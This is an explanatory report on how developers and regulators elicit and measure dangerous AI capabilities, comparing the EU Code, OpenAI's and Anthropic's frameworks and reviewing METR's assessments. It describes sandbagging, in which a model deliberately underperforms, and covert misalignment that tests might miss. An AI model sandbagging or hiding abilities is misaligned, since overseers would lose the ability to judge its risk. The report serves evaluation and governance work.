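If a developer uses four times as much training compute each year, a gain equivalent to 5 times the compute equals about 14 months of growth, and a gain equivalent to 20 times equals about 26 months. Better elicitation after release could therefore make a model perform like one the developer would not otherwise have trained for another year or two. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start below the level currently considered hazardous.

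The margin also has to cover progress between tests. DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the levels it considers dangerous. If a model doesn't reach the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests won't reach the dangerous level. Suppose danger begins at a time horizon of 10 hours, horizons double every five months, and tests take place every three months. The alert threshold can then be no higher than 6.6 hours. If the tests might also measure only half of a model's true horizon, the limit falls to 3.3 hours.

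AISI hopes that elicitation can help with these forecasts, since ordinary users may later be able to match the best result an expert team can get today. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and add safeguards if necessary. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't take them back, so it needs a margin large enough to cover every later improvement.

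In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research faster, but not yet by a factor of 2, and the margin was very small. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. If that estimate had a standard error of 0.2, the chance that the true factor was above 2 would be about 44%. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

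### Precaution and false alarms

Developers can act before a test proves that a model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and misuse. The company hadn't established that the model could give people with basic technical training significant help in making biological or similar weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

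Before these decisions, an ambiguous failure would have been a reason to keep the lighter safeguards. Under the precautionary approach, the developer had to add safeguards unless the evidence clearly ruled the capability out.

The 2025 decisions may have been false alarms, since the laboratory trial with 153 people found no significant benefit from models of that period. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen worrying results in uplift trials and had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Such attempts show that some people want this help, but they don't show that the models could have provided it.

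Amodei also listed the biological safeguards among the measures that had cost Anthropic a lot commercially. He was defending the company's record, so he had a reason to emphasise the cost, but false alarms do cause harm. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens also blocks some people who work on vaccines. If every new model sets off the alarm, staff may stop taking it seriously.

A simple calculation helps to weigh these costs. Safeguards are worth having if

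chance of capability × harm they would prevent > cost of the safeguards

After the bad test in the earlier example, there was an 18% chance that the model was capable, so the safeguards are worth having if the harm is more than about 6 times their cost. After the better test, the chance was 4%, so the harm has to be more than about 24 times their cost. A pandemic would easily meet either condition. For a modest increase in online fraud, the better test might justify removing a filter that annoys thousands of customers. Good elicitation can therefore save a developer money, although its immediate effect is often to raise the model's score.

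A false alarm is usually also easier to correct than a missed capability. A developer can relax a filter after a better test, but can't undo an attack or recall weights that people have downloaded. This reason for precaution is strongest when the harm would be severe and permanent, and much weaker when the developer could notice misuse early and stop it.

### The weight that inability claims still carry

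Because inability is hard to establish, developers could rely on safeguards and evidence of good behaviour instead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines both with a claim of inability. On the risk that a model might act against its developers' intentions, it argues that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. It lists as a limitation that the models' covert abilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

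In October, METR published an assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

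The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. Still, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, had also relied on the models' limited abilities a year earlier. The models had become far more capable in the meantime, yet inability was still the main reason to consider them safe.

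Evidence of inability has become harder to get over the same period. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's autonomy tests. The claim that they couldn't automate research depended largely on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

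In June, METR had been unable to bound the research and software abilities of Mythos 5, one of the main models in the August report. Those abilities aren't the same as covert ones, so the June result doesn't contradict the October review. But it suggests that confidence in the models' limits now depends more on trends and expert judgement than on tests they fail. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. If evaluators can no longer show that a model is incapable, developers will have to rely on the safeguards and alignment evidence that Jurkovic and colleagues found less convincing.

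## What elicitation standards require and how well they are met

When a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, the strength of the evidence that it lacks the capability depends on how hard the evaluators tried to help it succeed. For years, AI companies decided for themselves how hard to try. They described their approach in safety frameworks, which are company policies for testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to any they find. These frameworks have since become a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

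The EU's rules on elicitation are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks it may also indicate what other countries will come to expect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are the companies' own policies. The three documents differ on most of the basic questions:

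| | European Commission's Code | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose effort must evaluators match? | People likely to misuse the model, and the tools and scaffolds its users will have | The attackers in OpenAI's threat model | No rule |
| Must they test the model without refusals? | They must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate | Yes, refusals must be negligible | No rule |
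| Must they fine-tune it? | Fine-tuning is one of the suggested techniques | Yes, if OpenAI will release the weights | No rule |
| What must the developer report? | Methods, relevant results and at least five random samples from each test, to the EU's AI Office | The scope of testing, the evaluations and the reasons for releasing the model, to the public | Evaluation results and other evidence about risk, to the public |
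| Who checks? | The AI Office and, with exceptions, independent evaluators | An internal group, and outside evaluators if OpenAI thinks they are needed | Outside reviewers in certain cases |

Anthropic's evaluators may still consider the questions where its column has gaps. Anthropic may also have stricter obligations elsewhere, because the policy leaves some legal requirements to separate documents.

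The OpenAI column describes version 2 of its framework, from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. Version 2 has no safeguards for that level and only requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified some. OpenAI has also written a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for EU and Californian law.

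### Whose effort evaluators have to match

Under the Code, evaluators must use state-of-the-art elicitation and draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it. They must also test the model as people will ordinarily use it, including with any scaffold that developers already use with similar models. This rule is useful because changing the scaffold can change the score. Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have gained 36 points on CORE-Bench when a researcher switched to Claude Code, a scaffold its customers already had.

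Evaluators can't match an attacker's effort without knowing who the attacker is. The Code describes the outsiders who might steal a model as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It doesn't describe the people who might misuse a model in similar detail, so each developer chooses its own description.

Suppose a developer based its elicitation standard on the same ten people and took "several months" to mean three. Those attackers could put in 30 person-months of work. The Code suggests that evaluators should usually have at least 20 business days, or about a month, so matching the attackers in that time would take around 30 evaluators. Even 30 might not be enough, because extra people can't shorten an attempt that takes an agent several days.

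OpenAI's evaluators aim for the high end of what attackers could achieve, using the model's most capable settings and the best scaffolds available. OpenAI also treats the result of any one elicitation round as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". This is the right way to think about a score, but justifying lighter safeguards requires an upper bound on capability. In the framework, OpenAI promises to take the uncertainty into account but doesn't explain how. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* is a little more specific, mentioning safety margins and noting that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

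An early version of Anthropic's policy called for evaluators to spend 1% of compute on elicitation, or about $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort expected from attackers, along with informal estimates of how much future research might improve the results. The current policy, version 3.4, contains neither rule. In it, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case that a model is risky.

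The old rule was easy to check, but it measured resources used instead of results. A team could have used the whole 1% on prompts when the model needed better tools. The 2024 rule came closer to measuring results but was harder for an outsider to verify, and Version 3.4 gives outsiders even less to verify.

### Refusals and fine-tuning

OpenAI has the clearest rule on refusals. Evaluators must use a version of the model that almost never refuses the test for safety reasons, even if OpenAI has to make one. The Code gives evaluators access to a helpful-only version "if it exists", which by itself doesn't oblige the developer to make one. But the Code also requires enough engineering support to find and fix refusals and software bugs that artificially lower a score.

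Developers who sign the Code must also compare the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk once safeguards are in place. This makes it harder to count refusals twice, once as evidence that the model lacks a capability and again as a safeguard.

Under OpenAI's rule, whether evaluators should fine-tune a model depends on what attackers will be able to do. They should fine-tune it if the company plans to release the weights, for example, and a decision to let customers fine-tune an existing model can require a new assessment. This rule is reasonable for attackers who can only send prompts, but less so if someone might steal the weights, because thieves can fine-tune a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

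Fine-tuning can also help evaluators detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly. Evaluators need to know whether a model is sandbagging even when no attacker could retrain it. The Code lists fine-tuning among the ways to reduce both under-elicitation and sandbagging. OpenAI's framework treats sandbagging as a subject for further research. If evaluators find sandbagging, they should either use a method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's capabilities.

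### What the developer has to report

The Code has the strictest reporting rules. Before release, the developer must normally send a report to the AI Office, which enforces these parts of the AI Act. The report must explain how the developer elicited the model's abilities, how it scored the tests, and what access and resources the evaluators had. It must also compare the model's scores with human results where these exist.

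It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These samples could expose some of the faults described earlier, such as a grader that rejects right answers, but five samples can easily miss a fault. If a fault affects 10% of the runs, the chance that the sample includes an affected run is only 41%. If it affects 30%, roughly the share of attempts in which UK AISI found one model submitting refusals as answers, the chance rises to 83%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it first has to suspect that something is wrong.

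A developer must also update the report if new tools, more computation or better evaluation methods seriously undermine the original justification. For its most capable models, it normally has to send an update at least every six months. Developers publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They can remove sensitive details from the summary.

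Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and discloses where it has redacted text. At least 200 employees see the full version. OpenAI publishes results for its major releases and can also redact them. Neither company's policy requires it to publish how many runs failed because of refusals, bugs or exhausted budgets. Outsiders would need that number to interpret a low score.

### How a low score can prevent a second look

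A weakness of all three documents is that they can let evaluators skip closer examination because of a low score, when that examination might have shown the score was too low.

The Code normally requires developers to bring in independent evaluators, but it exempts "similarly safe or safer" models, which resemble one the developer has already assessed as safe. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on "light-weight benchmarks", apart from small increases that don't materially add to the risk. A test with a confusing answer format could give two models of very different ability the same score, so the new one might avoid independent evaluation. The Code does require a safety margin for measurement errors, and the exemption doesn't apply if the developer knows of other differences that would make the new model more dangerous.

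OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets a score on each that would suggest a dangerous capability. If the model doesn't reach those scores, the internal Safety Advisory Group can conclude that it is below the threshold and recommend no further action. The group can instead ask for a "deep dive", which might include expert red teaming or laboratory studies. But if a faulty scaffold lowers the scores on all the automated tests, the group may see no reason to ask for one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the tests.

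Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. This requirement doesn't apply if Anthropic's evidence wrongly puts a model below that threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also request a review. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on models that the company considered below the threshold, which goes further than its policy requires.

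The Code does at least require developers who use independent evaluators to give them adequate access, information, computation and time, and it bars developers from recording or analysing the evaluators' test runs without permission. It suggests giving evaluators 20 business days, much longer than the roughly ten days METR had with o1-preview in 2024 or the four days UK AISI had with a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. However, a developer can go ahead without independent evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

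According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them by demanding information, getting access to models or recalling them were not due to begin until 2 August 2026. Most of the evidence on how well companies meet the standards comes from before that date.

### What companies do in practice

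In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were underestimating their models' capabilities and not publishing enough for outsiders to tell by how much. He admitted that he had cherry-picked his examples because the public information didn't allow a systematic analysis.

Anthropic tested two models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, 0.24. But METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gap between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed this was because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though he allowed that there might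 be a good reason.

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score as about 0.72 by allowing for several attempts. If these were simple success rates, eight independent attempts would be enough to explain the difference, because 1 − 0.85^8 is about 0.73. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the first would greatly underestimate what the model could do for someone able to try again.

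Stein-Perlman also cited Meta's buffer-overflow tests, where better tools had raised the score from 5% to 100%. He noted that the model wasn't dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was correct even though its evidence didn't support it.

His larger complaint was about how companies interpret results. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three biology tests and did well on a fourth, yet the company concluded that the model was still below its threshold and didn't explain why. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had said that one set of biology questions was too easy to rule out danger. When it released Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the threshold on those questions and didn't mention the earlier warning. The companies needed to state in advance what result would change their minds, because better elicitation wouldn't have fixed either problem.

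No commenter on Stein-Perlman's post said they spoke for a company. One commenter defended the high thresholds, arguing that the tests leave out long-term memory and learning on the job, so a model can pass them and still have little practical use. On this view, under-elicitation matters less because even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model was dangerous. The argument is plausible for a biology quiz, but much less so for a test in which the model writes an exploit and the evaluator runs it.

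Anthropic had already admitted to some of these problems. An October 2024 review, included in its record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but it began tracking such gaps.

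Some practices had improved by the end of 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about elicitation for their latest models with what the Code asks for. Stein-Perlman had criticised OpenAI for allowing only one attempt at AI research tasks. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported allowing several attempts at some of these tasks and 12 at hacking challenges. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions, agent tools and prompts that it had revised after studying failures.

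Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts at each cyber task. On its AI research tests, it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours. Both options total about 32 hours, so the comparison can show whether the model does better with many short attempts or fewer long ones. The institute's summary of DeepMind's elicitation doesn't mention fine-tuning or a version of the model without refusals.

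The other five developers, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, reported nothing about elicitation for the models in the comparison, though they may have done some without publishing it. Three of those models, from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Meta, had downloadable weights, so anyone could fine-tune them and do more elicitation than users of the other models could.

Even detailed reports leave important gaps. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's system card listed helpful-only training, scaffolding and prompting as techniques used "where relevant", but did not specify which evaluations used which techniques. Readers therefore can't tell whether a low score on a particular test came from a model that was still refusing.

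### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the written promises of 12 companies, scoring each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

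One of the 65 criteria is whether the company justifies its claim that its elicitation matches what threat actors could do. A company could do this well and still have a low overall score, so the totals are better evidence about risk management in general than about elicitation. They also measure only what companies have promised to do. A company might test its models carefully without having promised to, or promise careful tests and not run them.

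Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and that some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation. Their assessment predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% doesn't apply to the current text. The policy has become less specific since 2024, at least on elicitation.

California's law may discourage precise promises. As Stelling and colleagues explain, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. Suppose one company promises to test every model with 50 million tokens per attempt, and another promises to use "appropriate" computation. If both use 10 million tokens, only the first has clearly broken its promise. The Code reduces this problem by setting the same minimum for every company that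 signs, but much of that minimum depends on terms like "state of the art" and "adequate", which the AI Office will have to interpret.

### Academic studies and the models they test

Policymakers also rely on academic studies, many of which test models that are already out of date. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers about language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates, of which 18,574 evaluated a model in an applied field such as medicine, law or coding. They compared the tested models with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI.

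The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may be too late, which would make the models look more outdated than they were, or researchers who report their dates may be quicker to test new models. In either case, the typical paper tested a model that was behind the best available.

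Testing an old model would be less of a problem if papers limited their conclusions to that model, but Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Many papers also omitted basic facts about elicitation. Of the full papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated whether it was on. A claim that "AI can't diagnose this disease" may therefore be based on a cheap model from two years ago with its reasoning switched off.

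Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests, so their audit doesn't show that a newer model would have passed. They illustrate how several weaknesses in a test could combine to leave only about 12% of a frontier model's performance. But that figure assumes the weaknesses are independent, and four of its components compare different models as well as different settings, so it isn't a good estimate of the effect of elicitation. Their proposed remedy is a 13-item checklist for authors, which would help readers see how weak a test was but wouldn't improve the test itself.

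### What child and animal research would add

Researchers who study children and animals have developed several precautions that the Code and the two company policies either omit or mention only as options. The comparison is this reference's own.

One precaution is to list a test's auxiliary demands. Rose and Blank could improve Piaget's number task because they had identified one such demand, the repeated question. The European Commission's Code suggests "controlling for confounding variables" as one way to show that a test is sound, but doesn't require evaluators to write those variables down. For a hacking task, the list might include the exact format of the flag, the syntax of each tool, the token limit and the need to continue without encouragement. Evaluators should also note before the test which of these demands an attacker would face.

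Another is to add a version of the test with fewer of these demands. The Code mentions rerunning a test under different conditions, such as with stronger prompts, as another optional way to show that the test is sound. DeepMind's comparison of short and long runs is a small example. But the documents don't include a version that evaluators have deliberately made easier in incidental ways, or a check that such a version still measures the same ability. In the hacking task, evaluators could accept any wrapper around the flag and give the agent a working example of each command, then check that a model known to be bad at hacking still fails.

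The framework's most important omission is a positive control, which is a test on models known to have the ability being evaluated. OpenAI wants its evaluations to have "high recall", meaning that they should detect most models that are above a threshold, but recall can only be measured with such a test. For example, if a procedure finds the hidden ability in 12 of 20 password-locked models, its recall for such models is about 60%.

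The Code calls for comparisons with human scores. These scores show that someone can pass the test, as the children's success did in Povinelli's begging experiment. But a scaffold's command syntax won't confuse a human expert the way it can confuse a model, so human success can't show that the test is fair to models.

The documents come closest to the older research in what they say about reading failed runs. The Code requires developers to allow enough engineering time to look for bugs and refusals, and suggests that they inspect the records in detail. It would be more useful if they also had to report what they found. Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 runs, and 12 of the failures were refusals, 8 were right answers that the grader rejected, 15 ran out of tokens and 25 were mistakes in the hacking itself. A regulator who saw this breakdown, and not just the 40% pass rate, would know that fewer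 than half of the failures are good evidence of inability.

### The case against stricter rules

Precise rules can soon become obsolete. Anthropic dropped the 1% rule and other specific requirements in 2024 because, it said, new research kept changing which methods worked best. In UK AISI's experience, a token limit that was generous in 2024 was far too low two years later. The risk of obsolescence is a good argument against writing a token limit into law, but a weaker one against requiring a positive control or a count of failures by cause, because evaluators can do both with whatever methods are current.

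Cost is a more general objection. At UK AISI's average of about $10 per attempt, ten attempts at each of 40 tasks would cost $4,000. Adding an easier version would double that, and running the original test on 20 password-locked models would add $80,000 before counting the cost of training them. A large developer can afford this, but a small company or a nonprofit might not be able to. Skilled evaluators are also scarce, and the same people may be needed to build safeguards. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead, so developers already have to choose where to spend their safety resources. It would make sense to reserve the full procedure for developers that want to use a low score to justify lighter safeguards. A developer that adds the safeguards anyway has less need to prove that its model lacks the capability.

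Time for elicitation is harder to find. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that one round of evaluations was three days late, partly because its teams were improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that teams wouldn't have to rush. Requiring more work by the same deadline may therefore produce worse tests. But a longer interval also lets capabilities grow more between tests. If a model's time horizon doubles every five months, it grows by about half in three months and more than doubles in six. Evaluators could use the time better by building the easier versions of tasks and the positive controls before a new model is ready.

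Detailed reports could also help attackers. A prompt or scaffold that brings out a hidden ability to make weapons is dangerous in itself, and the more thorough the elicitation, the more useful its description would be to them. This is a strong reason not to publish every method, but developers can still show the methods to a regulator, as the Code requires. They can also publish how many attempts they made, how often their positive controls worked and why runs failed, because attackers couldn't repeat the work from that information.

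Stricter elicitation can also produce scores that are too high. If evaluators try 50 prompts and report the best result, part of that result will be luck, and fine-tuning may teach a model something new. Allowing several attempts can overstate how useful a model is to someone who has to trust its first answer. For that person, DeepMind's 0.15 is a better guide than its 0.72, which suits someone who can check each result. The Code takes a sensible middle position by defining elicitation in terms of the abilities that people "can likely" bring out of a model, not the highest score that anyone can produce. Developers can avoid much of the problem by publishing the success rate for single attempts as well as for several, as US AISI did for o1.
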